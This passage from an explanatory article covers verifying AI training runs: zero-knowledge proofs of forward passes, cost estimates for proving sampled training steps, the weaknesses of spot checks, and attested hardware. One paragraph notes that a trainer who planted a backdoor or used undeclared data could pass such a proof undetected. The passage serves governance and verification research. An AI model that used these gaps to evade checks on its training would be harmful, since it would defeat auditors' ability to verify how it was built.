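3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them.
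4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the stated result.

The proof covers a forward pass but no backward pass or optimizer update, so the computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. For 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the network's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

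The proof doesn't show where the weights came from. A trainer who skipped a tenth of the steps, used undeclared data, copied someone else's model or planted a backdoor could pass if the loss is low enough. The auditor can measure something else, such as how the model responds to harmful requests, but would still need to include the trigger in the test to notice the backdoor.

This may be enough for a customer who wants a model of a certain quality and doesn't care how the trainer produced it. It can't replace a check of the training steps for establishing which data the model saw or how much computing the run used.

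### Are proofs practical for the largest runs?

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast that a workable prototype for the largest training runs could be ready within about three years, with single-digit overhead for the trainer. Earlier assessments were much more pessimistic. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such proofs couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of gradient updates on models with billions of weights. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) reported an estimate that the proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

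The forecast is so much lower because the trainer would commit to values from every step but prove only a sample of them. At each step, the trainer would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer, and a device on the network would record hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor would later pick steps or parts of steps, and the trainer would rerun them and prove that randomly chosen entries follow from the committed values. The proof would follow the GPU's floating-point rules, so it would apply to the computation the GPU actually performed.

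Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work out the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, with an assumed training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Share of the training budget |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% |
| Proofs for a sample of steps and operations | 0.33% |

Proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000. The plan includes ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones, each covering a single operation or a few layers. With ten of 100,000 steps proved in full, any particular step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them, so this approach shares the main weakness of spot checks.

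The proof of a "full" step also relies on sampling. The design checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, because Freivalds' test would reject honestly computed results due to rounding. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$. But a single wrong entry in a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix has only a 1 in 58,000 chance of being in the sample.

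By the same estimates, proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Checking every entry of every matrix would cost roughly 100,000 times more than that. The optimists and the pessimists therefore disagree mainly about whether a sample is good enough, not about the price of a complete proof.

A few random checks are enough for some questions. Suppose a government limits the amount of training data, and a trainer secretly uses twice as much as it declared. Half of the steps then use undeclared data, and seven random checks of the inputs have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of these steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs for enforcing a limit on computing would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

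The three-year schedule looks optimistic. Nobody has yet produced a proof of backpropagation in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model, even one with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this among 13 open problems, call it their riskiest milestone, and say that failure would force them to redesign the system. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The team measured the overhead of determinism with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Splitting each layer across several GPUs, as large runs often do, would increase that overhead.

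### Attested hardware

A third option is attestation, in which a protected part of a processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Attestation takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that saves intermediate values during training and later recomputes a sample of them in protected hardware. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 percent.

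But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer to guard its keys and to have designed the protection well, and trust that nobody tampered with the chip in transit or at the data center. When Tramèr and Boneh built their system on Intel processors in 2018, researchers had recently found several ways to extract secrets from those processors. In international agreements, a government may also not want to rely on another country's chip maker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer proofs, and estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. Still, the early version of their design relies on attested network cards.

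A signature also doesn't guarantee that the arithmetic is correct. An attested GPU with a faulty multiplier will sign a statement that it ran the right program, even though the gradient is wrong.
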